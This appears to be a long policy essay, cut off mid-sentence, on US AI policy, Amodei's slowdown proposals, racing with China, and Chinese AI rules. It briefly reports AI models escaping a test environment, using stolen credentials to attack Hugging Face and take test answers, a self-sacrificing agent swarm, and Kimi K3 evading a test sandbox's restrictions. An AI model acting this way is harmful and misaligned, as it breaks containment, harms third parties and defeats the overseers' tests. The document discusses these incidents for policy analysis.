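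The claim about workers depends least on beating China, since American workers could also gain from AI invented elsewhere. Vance said that AI will "never replace human beings" and will make people "more productive, more prosperous, and more free", according to Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup*. According to Hujber, the Action Plan backs this with retraining, lessons in using AI and a research hub to study AI's effects on jobs. The president's new name for the technology, "super intelligence", makes Vance's promise harder to believe, because if AI really becomes that, it will be able to do most of the work that people now do.

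Vance called AI as important as the steam engine, as Adamson and Madhani reported in *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the steam engine’* (2025). His comparison shows that wages could lag behind growth even if the jobs survive. The economic historian Robert Allen found that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. From 1840 to 1900 wages grew faster than output. The gains eventually reached British workers, but many who lived through the first sixty years died before then. A policy for today's workers would therefore need more than growth, and retraining helps only if there are jobs to retrain for.

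### Karp and the engineer's duty to the nation

Alex Karp, who heads Palantir, presents helping America lead in AI as a personal obligation for engineers. In *The Technological Republic* (2025), Karp and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska argue that the American state helped to create Silicon Valley by funding its early research, and that Silicon Valley then wasted its talent on photo-sharing apps and online advertising. They criticise engineers who accept the protection of the armed forces but won't work for them, such as the Google employees who protested in 2018 against a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage. They believe deterrence will soon depend on AI as it once depended on nuclear weapons. They argue that America's enemies will build AI weapons whatever American engineers decide, so engineers owe it to their country to help defend it.

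Karp sells software to the military, so the duty he describes would help his business. The argument from gratitude is still serious. People who have gained a great deal from public institutions do owe something in return, and a democracy that nobody is willing to defend will not last. But gratitude does not determine how they should give back. An engineer could do so by paying taxes, teaching, or making hospital software more secure.

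A duty to the nation can also require an engineer to refuse to build a new weapon, for instance if the engineer concludes that it can't reliably tell soldiers from civilians or that nobody could switch it off. Building such a weapon would be hard to justify as service to the country. The duty doesn't favour light regulation either. If AI companies owe the public a debt, Congress is entitled to make them meet it, for instance by requiring them to pay for independent testing.

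Chinese engineers could make the same argument from gratitude, since their state has also paid for research and education. Karp would presumably answer that free societies deserve a loyalty that dictatorships do not. This is a good answer, but it means engineers owe loyalty to freedom first and to the state only while it protects freedom.

### The June 2026 order and Anthropic's withdrawn models

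In June 2026 the administration began to control frontier models directly. On 2 June Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order also set up a clearinghouse through which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, could work together on software flaws. Al Habtoor Research Centre notes that the order expressly creates no mandatory licence. An article in Just Security pointed out that Trump would have needed an existing statute, or a new one from Congress, to impose licences lawfully.

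Ten days later the Commerce Department relied on export control law to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and its public version, Claude Fable 5. Export controls normally restrict what leaves the country, but American law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but Americans lost access too. The models returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

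On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. According to RANE (2026), OpenAI said it did not want this kind of process to become the "long-term default" but thought co-operating was the best way to get the models to more people.

The administration says this was not regulation. It says the order was voluntary and that the government stepped in over particular models because it feared for national security. In September Trump cited the case as a success, posting that his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. The policy behind this account is consistent, since a government that considers AI the foundation of national power has good reason to keep the best models from its rivals, just as it restricts the sale of fighter jets. But this reasoning doesn't explain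 why Americans should lose the models as well.

Conner (2026), in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a licensing system in practice. After June, companies and their customers had to expect that the Commerce Department might take a frontier model off the market if it was released without the government's approval. A company facing that risk will wait for approval whether or not the law requires it. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank much friendlier to the industry, had already called the order a system of involuntary preapproval.

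The system also lacks the public rules that make ordinary licensing tolerable. A driver, for example, knows who needs a licence, what the test involves and how to appeal. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finished its framework for frontier models in early August but kept it secret. In October Conner could not find out which models it covered, who had been allowed to read it, or whether a company could still share a new model with a friendly foreign government.

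The administration's words and actions often diverged in this period:

| What Trump or the administration said | What the administration did |
|---|---|
| 2 June 2026: early access is voluntary | 12 June: forced Anthropic to withdraw two models |
| 14 September: the danger of AI is a hoax | 29 September: announced an accord on internal and external reviews of AI |
| 19 November: the United States opposes any regulation that would "stifle" AI | The same month: issued a rule requiring data-centre operators in five countries to get American licences before supplying advanced chips |

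The last row is the easiest to reconcile with wanting few rules at home, because the rule is aimed at a rival. Business Standard explains that it is meant to stop China from using American chips through data centres abroad. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models is the hardest to reconcile, since it was a much harsher restriction on an American company than anything in California's SB 53. Biden's 2023 order, which Trump revoked as soon as he returned to office, had required developers to report their safety tests but not to wait for permission. By late June, some people in the industry were longing for Biden-style rules, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

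Critics disagree about the remedy. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks the June order had the right structure but should have been mandatory. An article from AEI, a free-market think tank, opposes all government vetting, arguing that it would slow American companies and protect large ones from new competitors. The article would rather let practitioners develop standards by trial and error. This has the same weakness as Andreessen's case for experiment, because some errors leave no chance to try again. RANE uses the administration's own argument against it, warning that the restrictions could hand Chinese companies a victory.

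### Undefined leadership, shared danger and lost values

Neither Vance nor the Action Plan defines leadership precisely enough to show when the United States has it. It could mean having the most capable model, the most computing power, the most users abroad or the armed forces that make best use of AI. These goals conflict. Restricting chip sales protects a lead in computing power but gives other countries a reason to buy from China. Releasing open-weight models attracts users but also gives the models to every rival. Trump told the United Nations that the United States was "leading in virtually everything", but he did not say how large a lead the country would need before it could accept a safety rule. Without such a threshold, the argument could rule out safety measures indefinitely.

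A supporter can fairly reply that nobody defined "strength" in the Cold War either, and that governments often have to pursue goals they can't measure. That justifies some vagueness, but officials who say a particular rule would make America lose its lead should be able to explain which lead they mean and how the rule would reduce it. A duty to report incidents within 15 days, for instance, doesn't reduce anyone's supply of chips.

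A second objection is that an American victory would not remove a danger that everyone shares. In July 2026, AI models made by the American company OpenAI carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, which is based in New York. Two months later, OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

The best reply is that somebody will build the most powerful AI, and that a careful leader is safer than a careless one. A country that is well ahead can stop to fix a problem without losing its lead. This is a good reason to want a lead, if the leader is willing to give up some of it for safety. A government that regards the danger as a hoax has no reason to do so. Xi Jinping called for AI to stay under human control at the same meeting in Shenzhen where Trump spoke against regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation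 as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi may not mean it, but the United States could test that by proposing terms.

Finally, a state may lose the values it is racing to defend. Vance objects to governments that use AI to control what people say. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, points out that the Chinese government can veto AI products and that American vetting could come to resemble this. If officials can stop a company from earning money until they approve its model, they can attach conditions to their approval. They might start with conditions about cyberattacks and later add some about politics.

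Anthropic's case makes this worry concrete. The company had insisted on limits to the military's use of its models, and the Pentagon then tried to label it a security risk. A critic in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspects that the June withdrawal was part of the same feud rather than a response to real alarm about the models. The administration has cited security. Keeping the criteria secret is a serious fault in itself, because outsiders can't tell an honest decision from an act of revenge.

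Defenders of emergency powers can point out that democracies have taken such powers before and given them up. The United States created an Office of Censorship after Pearl Harbor and closed it in 1945. But the same government interned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, and Congress did not apologise until 1988. Powers taken to win a race for undefined leadership would need an expiry date written into law, because such a race, unlike the war, has no end that everyone could recognise.

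## Dario Amodei's call to slow down and the objection that China would not

Dario Amodei agrees with the White House that a Chinese lead in AI would be dangerous, yet he wants American companies to slow down. His critics answer that China would not slow down. This is the unilateral-burden argument, which claims that regulation slows only the country that adopts it. Opponents of binding oversight raise it against almost every proposal. The argument rests mostly on facts that people can check, unlike an appeal to scripture.

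### From a request for tools to an outline of a law

The employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier*, released on 28 July 2026 and signed by Amodei, said that "each company—and country" is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone at once. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, linked the statement's timing to the attack on Hugging Face. Two OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment, used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's systems, and taken the answers to the test they were being given.

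By September, Amodei wanted the slowdown itself, for two reasons he gives in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first is that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second is the Hugging Face attack, in which a swarm of AI agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack and sacrificed themselves for the group's success. He fears that within six to twelve months, a more capable but no better behaved swarm could take over the whole internet.

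Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, so an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom gives much the same reason for pausing late rather than early.

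The September plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in this way. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for anyone else.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. They would need government help, because competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking competition law.
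3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as this is possible and as far as each side can check what the other does.

The steps don't have to happen strictly in this order. But the first requires nothing from China and slows a company down only a little, so the unilateral-burden argument hardly applies to it. The argument is stronger against the second step, and the third is meant to answer it.

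The essay appeared on Saturday 12 September. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night. Sam Altman of OpenAI had already spoken in July of a "need" to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Elon Musk's agreement was more surprising, since xAI competes with both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, had come out against slowing down two days before the essay, and Trump replied that whoever wins AI wins. Altman and Musk gave up less than their agreement might suggest, because each would benefit from a slowdown that also bound his rivals, and endorsing one does not commit either of them to slowing down alone.

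Amodei's sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), followed on 30 November and outlines a federal law with five parts. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes much of the detail:

| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | A company assesses the risks whenever it starts to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and discloses serious incidents |
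| Testing and auditing | Government agencies, or organisations they license, test every frontier model |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with employee-like access check that safety practices work as described |
| A speed limit | For 60 to 90 days at first, a company may not use a much more capable new model to improve its successors |
| Pacing | The government blocks models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety |

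The speed limit is the newest idea. AI companies have long used their models for small research jobs, such as writing code to filter data, and Amodei sees no harm in that. He wants to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds the next while no human understands what is happening. A waiting period would give people time to examine each model before it helps make another. Anthropic said it would try a 14-day version on its own.

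In the sequel, Amodei also rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

### How much time the American lead can buy

In the September essay, Amodei says that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, because after that Chinese projects would pull ahead. Bauschard (2026) quotes the passage in *The Race to What?*. Amodei expects that Chinese projects would take the alignment risks that American companies are trying to avoid, and that even if no harm came of those risks, the projects could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones.

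This limit creates a difficulty for Amodei's plan, because he wants an extra year or two. *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that in June 2026 David Sacks, who had recently left his post as Trump's AI adviser, put the American lead at only six to nine months. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei suggested that a two-year lead could allow six months of safety work. If the US used the same quarter of its lead under Sacks's estimate, it would have seven to ten weeks for that work.

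The United States could gain more time by holding China back, which would lengthen its lead, or by persuading China to slow down too. According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Amodei took the first approach, asking Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment for making them, and to stop Chinese companies from renting foreign data centres. Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, thinks only persuasion can work, because he expects that making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than any American lead. He would pause AI research now, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to China.

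These two approaches conflict. China's commerce ministry condemned Amodei's essay within two days. A reader's letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), objects that nobody can call China a "grave danger" and then expect it to negotiate. The letter cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate with it against a common threat. That study did not cover political leaders, and hostile governments have signed arms treaties before. Deciding what to offer China is harder. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI progress to secure a mutual deal. But a threat helps in bargaining only if the other side can end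 it, and Amodei wants to keep the chip controls during the talks.

Amodei praised one small success, the steps the White House took in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The two governments can evidently agree on something while the controls stay in place, though a hotline would not limit either country's AI.

### The premises of the unilateral-burden argument

Written out in full, the argument is:

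1. The country that leads in AI will have a decisive advantage. (Factual)
2. American rules would use up the American lead. (Factual)
3. China will not slow down. (Factual)
4. The dangers that the rules were supposed to prevent will therefore come from China instead. (Factual)
5. A government should not impose a cost on its own people that brings them no benefit. (Moral)
6. Therefore the United States should not regulate AI unless China does.

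The objection that China would not slow down appeals to people who disagree about nearly everything else because almost everyone accepts its moral premise. It is strongest against a long halt by American companies alone. The United States would give up the benefits of better AI, and the most dangerous systems would still arrive a little later in another country, where American safety researchers would have no influence over them.

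Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, wants people who warn about a Chinese lead in AI to name a specific gap, because a country can lead in model quality, cyber defence, robotics or the use of AI in factories without leading in all of them. For example, China would have a serious strategic advantage if it could break into American weapons systems and the United States could neither detect nor repel the attack, but not if China only moved up one place on a general ranking of models.

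In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026), who writes for the research group Forethought, gives a second reason to worry less about which country has the best model. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, so even if their models were equally good, the United States could run nine times as many of them. If China put half its computing power into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left over as China for its economy and armed forces. On these figures, slower research would not reduce the most important US advantage, which is computing power.

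Whether rules would use up America's lead depends on the rule. Lifland's group has modelled the 60-to-90-day waiting period, on the generous assumption that it applied to every improvement in a model from January 2027. In the group's median forecasts, which are very uncertain, the rule delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If the lead is six to nine months, as Sacks estimates, the first delay would use up between a fifth and a third of it, and the second between two-fifths and five-sixths, which is a real loss. Publishing a safety plan would use up almost none of it. Amodei made this point in defence of California's SB 53, arguing that state rules were not the real risk to American leadership.

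Parrack thinks that pacing might not slow the United States at all, because accidents also cause delays. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks or months in 2026. He also thinks American companies could make up lost time. A leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, and he estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. At that rate, a company that gave up three months would recover them in a little over three months of full-speed work.

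That estimate has two weak points. First, if Chinese spies can copy an American model's weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), the United States could lose its lead overnight, whether or not it has regulated AI. Parrack uses this as an argument for pacing, since companies need time to secure their laboratories. Second, the American advantage in computing power depends on export controls. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) said in December that these could move towards either strict enforcement or deal-making with Beijing, but that a middle path was most likely. Selling China advanced chips would also reduce the American advantage, so people who favour such sales are poorly placed to object that safety rules endanger it.

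In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin calls it "complete BS" that China would keep racing if the United States slowed down. He is too confident, because nobody has tested this. But the objection that China would not slow down could mean either that Beijing would not choose to slow its companies, although it already regulates them, or that Chinese progress would continue at the same speed whatever Americans did. The second is much less likely.

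Chinese progress depends partly on American progress. A company that is behind can train its model on a better model's answers, which is called distillation. It can also copy published methods, hire people who know the unpublished ones, and use American chips. Anthropic itself warned in May 2026 that an authoritarian victory in AI might come "on the back of American compute". If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would soon have less to copy. They would probably catch up, but they would then have to make discoveries themselves, which is slower. An American slowdown would therefore do more to shrink the lead than to raise China's chance of pulling far ahead.

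Nobody has measured how large this effect is, and it will weaken if Chinese companies automate their own research, because they would then depend less on ideas from abroad. But the same dependence is a reason not to rely on racing to stay ahead. If China can quickly copy whatever Americans invent, speeding up American research also speeds up China's.

### Sunstein's distinction between domestic and shared harms

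The fourth premise, that American rules would achieve nothing by themselves, is the weakest. Cass Sunstein, a law professor who oversaw federal regulation under President Obama, explains why in *AI Regulation and the China Question* (2026) by comparing AI with pollution. He notes that nobody says the United States should have no Clean Air Act until China passes one. Smoke from an American power station harms Americans, so an American law against it helps them whatever China does.

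Limits on greenhouse gases are different because the whole world shares the climate. Sunstein still thinks it is wrong to wait for China, because American cuts slightly reduce the harm to Americans, remove other pollutants that kill people, and may encourage other countries to act.

Many AI rules resemble the Clean Air Act. American companies can already be sued for libel and fraud, and it would be absurd to suspend those laws until China adopted them. Sunstein would support a federal AI commission that extended such protections, for instance to cybersecurity, as long as it did not stifle useful innovation or endanger national interests. But he warns that a rule against AI cyberattacks could backfire if it also delayed the AI that defends against them.

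A third group, which Sunstein does not discuss separately, consists of rules that achieve little unless nearly everyone follows them:

| Kind of rule | Closest comparison | What the United States gains by acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for fraud or libel by AI | Clean Air Act | Nearly all of the benefit |
| Testing frontier models for loss of control | Limits on greenhouse gases | Less danger from American models, but not from Chinese ones |
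| Stopping superintelligence from existing anywhere | A disarmament treaty | A delay, unless others stop too |

Matt Reardon, a reader who commented on Sunstein's essay, objected that the current debate is about rules strong enough to protect humanity from extinction, in a contest where the winner might take everything, and that few people are arguing about libel. This is a fair description, but it does not make the fourth premise true, because the middle row of the table covers much of that danger. If American companies are ahead, the first AI to escape control will probably be American.

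A made-up example shows how much a country might gain by acting alone. Suppose American AI has a 6 per cent chance of causing a global catastrophe and Chinese AI, independently, a 4 per cent chance. The total risk is about 9.8 per cent. If American rules halved the American risk and China did nothing, the total would fall to about 6.9 per cent. The benefit would disappear only if the rules also raised the Chinese risk to about 7 per cent, perhaps because careless Chinese companies took the lead. A serious version of the unilateral-burden argument would have to include the claim that something like this would happen, because the fact that China has not signed up does not by itself cancel the benefit.

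### A game with two countries

Axios compared the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, although both would do better if both cooperated. The comparison also works for countries. Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to pace AI or race, and higher scores mean better results for that country. If both pace, each scores 3. If only one races, it scores 4 for its lead and the other scores 1. If both race, each scores 2.

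In this game, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. If China slows down, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing down. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 2, although both would have got 3 by slowing down together. People who make the unilateral-burden argument usually have something like this in mind.

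The game leaves out the chance that racing leads to a disaster for both countries. To include this shared danger, we can subtract 1.5 from both scores if one country races, or 2 if both do. The final column uses 3 instead of 2.

| What the countries do | American score, no shared danger | Danger of 1.5 or 2 | Danger of 1.5 or 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| The United States races, China paces | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
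| The United States paces, China races | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Both race | 2 | 0 | −1 |

With the smaller danger, each country should do whatever the other does. If the other country paces, pacing is worth 3 and racing 2.5, but if it races, pacing is worth −0.5 and racing 0. On these numbers, a country should pace if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do so. Each side therefore needs to know that the other sees the danger too. This gave John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, a good reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*. He said that it helps to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary.

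With the larger danger, slowing down is best whatever the other country does, since a payoff of −0.5 is better than −1. The United States should then slow down even if it is certain that China won't.

Whether it makes sense to race against a racer depends on how much danger a second racer adds, not on how dangerous the race is overall. In the middle column the second racer adds 0.5, which is less than the 1 point it gains by not falling behind, so it does better to race. In the last column it adds 1.5, so it does better to hold back. A second racer could add a lot of danger, because two companies or countries that are afraid of losing will both cut back on testing. But someone who thinks that a single careless racer would probably doom everyone has less reason to hold back once the other side is racing, because a second racer can't add much to a danger that is already so high.

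Four real quantities decide which column the world is in:

- how much a country gains by leading, and loses by falling behind;
- how likely a lone racer is to lose control of its AI;
- how much a second racer adds to that danger;
- what each government believes about the first three, since governments act on their beliefs.

The fourth explains why evidence about accidents matters to diplomacy. If Chinese officials studied the Hugging Face attack and concluded that the same could happen to them, they would move to a different column even if the technology had not changed. Trump's claim that the danger is a hoax would put the United States in the first column.

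The game also treats the countries as equals, which they are not. If both countries paced, China might stay in second place for good. If it scored that outcome at 1.5 instead of 3, it would race even in the last column when the United States paced, because racing would bring it 2.5. These scores illustrate Salib's point. Washington could raise the 1.5 by offering terms such as a share in the benefits of American AI, or lower the 2.5 by threatening to throttle Chinese AI.

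### What verification would change

In the game described so far, each country chooses once, without seeing what the other chose. If inspectors found that one country was racing, the other could start racing too, so the cheat would gain only a temporary advantage.

Suppose the countries play the first version of the game, in which a country always does better by racing, once a year under a ten-year agreement. A country that keeps its word scores 3 a year, or 30 in total. A country that cheats from the start scores 4 a year until inspectors catch it, and 2 a year afterwards because both now race. Its total is 22 if they catch it after one year and 40 if they never do. A country therefore gains by cheating only if it can expect to hide it for more than five years.

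The timing would be much tighter in AI. If recursive self-improvement could turn a small advantage into a decisive one within three months, inspectors would have to discover cheating sooner than that. Cheating also becomes tempting again as an agreement nears its end, because little future cooperation is left to lose. People who fear permanent controls want an AI treaty to have an expiry date, so the two sides would need to renew it well before then.

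Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for "verifiability". They could show American companies that their domestic competitors were keeping to a limit, but they would not by themselves reassure China. METR, the evaluator he suggests, is American, and China would presumably want inspectors who were neutral or whom it had chosen, just as the United States would not take a Chinese institute's word about Chinese companies. As the Council on Foreign Relations notes, Anthropic itself has concluded that a meaningful slowdown would require well-resourced laboratories in several countries to agree. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* nevertheless suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good. That would give American regulators practice in measuring AI research at home before they had to measure it in a rival country.

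### "A gift to China"

In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, published by the magazine UnHerd, Leavy (2026) says a country can win in AI either by reaching superintelligence first or by owning the open-weight models that everyone else builds on. Leavy thinks Amodei's plan would harm America's chances of both. China already leads in open-weight models, and people downloaded its Qwen model three billion times in six months. Developing countries that build on Chinese models may come to depend on China. Amodei's plan assumes that somebody always controls a model and can withdraw it, but nobody can withdraw a model that anyone may download.

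Leavy is right that safety rules fit open-weight models badly. A company can fix a mistake in a model it runs on its own computers, but not in copies that others have downloaded, which is a reason to test open-weight models more thoroughly before release. The great majority of these models are also well behind the frontier, so a rule for frontier models need not affect them. Leavy's two ways to win also conflict, because an open-weight release gives the model to Chinese companies too.

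Amodei's answer to the general charge is that the United States has other ways to restrain China. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises his argument that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and can protect that advantage with export controls. Amodei supports three bills on such controls. This is a good answer for precautions that cause delays of weeks or a few months, but it doesn't cover the year or two that he asked for in September.

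### Anthropic's interest in a slowdown

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks whether the industry should regulate itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and has boasted of a potential market of $30 trillion. A slowdown that held every company to the same pace would tend to preserve the current order, with Anthropic in the lead.

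The November essay answers part of this criticism. In it, Amodei renews his June proposal to let the government block dangerous models, including Anthropic's. He also opposes using federal law to stop states from going further, and says complying with the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company that only wanted to lock in its position would be unlikely to take these last two positions.

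On 18 November, twelve days before that essay, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, had released a harsher attack. Its statement called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the company's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. They counted more than a thousand signatories within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark.

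The signers range from safety researchers to accelerationists, so they can't all want the same remedy. One might think Anthropic is moving too fast, and another that its warnings are hypocritical. Their statement is therefore better evidence of distrust than of support for any policy. But the February decision can fairly be criticized. A company that won't promise to stop unless its competitors stop is applying the unilateral-burden argument to itself, which weakens its position when it tells Washington that the argument is wrong.

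Amodei defends Anthropic with what he calls the Race to the Top. In his account, Anthropic adopts a safety practice that attracts recruits and customers, which pushes other companies to copy it. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. He concedes that a leading company also speeds up the whole field and that Anthropic has made many mistakes, but says it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for safety. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

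Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic encourages its competitors to race to superintelligence as well as to the top. He also points to a footnote in which Amodei admits that setting an example still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. If so, it is a weak reason for being first.

Anthropic's voluntary steps are some evidence of how much it will sacrifice. Lifland estimates that the 14-day waiting period, if Anthropic kept it up, would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Anthropic also delayed the start of a large training run by six weeks, but other research continued in the meantime, so Lifland thinks the delay pushed back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Neither step would slow development to near the pace that Amodei says safety requires.

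### An unproved race

Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he complains that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without showing how a slightly better model would turn into military domination. Drones need minerals, factories, engineers and supply lines as well as software. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* more bluntly describes "the elements of religious dogma" in Anthropic's writing about China, including an unwillingness to consider contrary evidence. Its author left evangelicalism but still goes to church. The comparison is rude but useful, because Anthropic could answer it by saying what evidence would change its mind.

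Bauschard also argues that Amodei contradicts himself, warning that AI may escape human control when he writes about safety but treating it as an obedient weapon of the Chinese state when he writes about China. Amodei partly answers this in the passage Bauschard quotes, where he treats these as two separate possibilities. Chinese projects might lose control of their AI, and if they kept control, they could use it to dominate others. Either outcome would be bad for the United States. The criticism is stronger against people who want to win the race by going at full speed, since they have to assume that American AI will stay obedient even though nobody has had time to make sure.

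His most worrying point comes from a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or sabotage the American effort if they thought American companies were close to human-level AI. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so a war there would slow AI more brutally than any regulation. The danger grows with the size of the American lead and with China's belief that the United States would use it. Both Amodei's chip controls and Trump's race therefore carry this danger, which gives both men a reason to tell Beijing what they would do with a lead.

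## What China and the European Union require of AI developers

America's two most important rivals in AI, China and the European Union, both regulate it, though opponents of regulation often say that America's rivals don't. China has regulated AI since 2022 and makes companies register a chatbot before the public can use it. The European Union has a detailed AI law. But neither limits how fast companies may improve their models, so an American limit like the one Amodei proposes would have no counterpart in either place.

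### China's rules since 2022

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, has worked with other agencies to regulate AI one use at a time rather than through a single AI law.

China's first rules, in force since March 2022, cover the algorithms that choose what people see in news feeds and online shops. Companies must let users switch off personalised recommendations, and may not use customers' habits to charge them unreasonable prices. They must also promote "positive energy", the Communist Party's term for uplifting and politically acceptable content.

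China's rules on synthetic media took effect in January 2023. Companies that offer such editing tools must check who their users are, tell them to get consent from the person whose face or voice is edited, and label results that could mislead the public. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to keep its output in line with "core socialist values". Since September 2025, they have also had to attach a hidden label to AI-generated files and, in many cases, a visible one.

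Several more steps came in 2026:

- **January:** An amended Cybersecurity Law took effect. It tells the state to support AI innovation and strengthen safety supervision, but Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* notes that it sets no detailed duties.
- **April:** Ten agencies issued measures on the ethical review of AI research, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*.
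- **May:** The CAC and other agencies told developers of AI agents to improve their ability to detect and block bad behaviour, and to leave final decisions to users.
- **July:** China introduced rules for chatbots that imitate people. Some large platforms suspended their role-play characters in response, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.
- **October:** Two ministries proposed export controls on AI.
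- **November:** An official of the state planning agency promised to speed up work on a comprehensive AI law and to set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, as Caixin's *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026) reported. The legislature has had such a law in its plans since 2025 but has published no official draft.

The Carnegie Endowment (2023) found that controlling information was a central goal of China's rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI. But academics, journalists and technology companies' researchers also helped to shape the rules, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). That may be why the rules on recommendation algorithms also protect shoppers and delivery drivers.

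| Purpose | Main rules | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Control of political content | Generative AI rules | Strict: officials check a service before launch and can remove it later |
| Consumer protection | Rules on recommendations, synthetic media, labels and human-like chatbots | Uneven: officials run periodic campaigns, and users can crop out a visible label |
| Preventing catastrophe | Safety frameworks and guidelines for agents | Weak: most of this is advice |

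The CAC reported that it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products in the first stage of a 2025 campaign. These included services that had launched without registering and apps that undress people in photographs.

Chinese regulators take the risk of catastrophe seriously in their official documents. A framework issued in September 2024 included the risk that future AI might copy itself, gather resources and compete with humans for control. An expanded version a year later added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The concern is justified, because in August 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British government test environment. Yet China, unlike Amodei, has not proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies.

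### Registering a chatbot

Suppose a company in Shanghai has trained its own model and wants to offer it to the public as a chatbot. It needed no permission to train the model, because the generative AI rules exempt research and products that the Chinese public can't use. As Bit Wise, in *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard*, explains, those rules are rather abstract, so engineers depend on a technical document for the details. A translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, shows that the document covers familiar risks such as bias and copyright infringement, but also answers about Chinese politics and history. The company has to:

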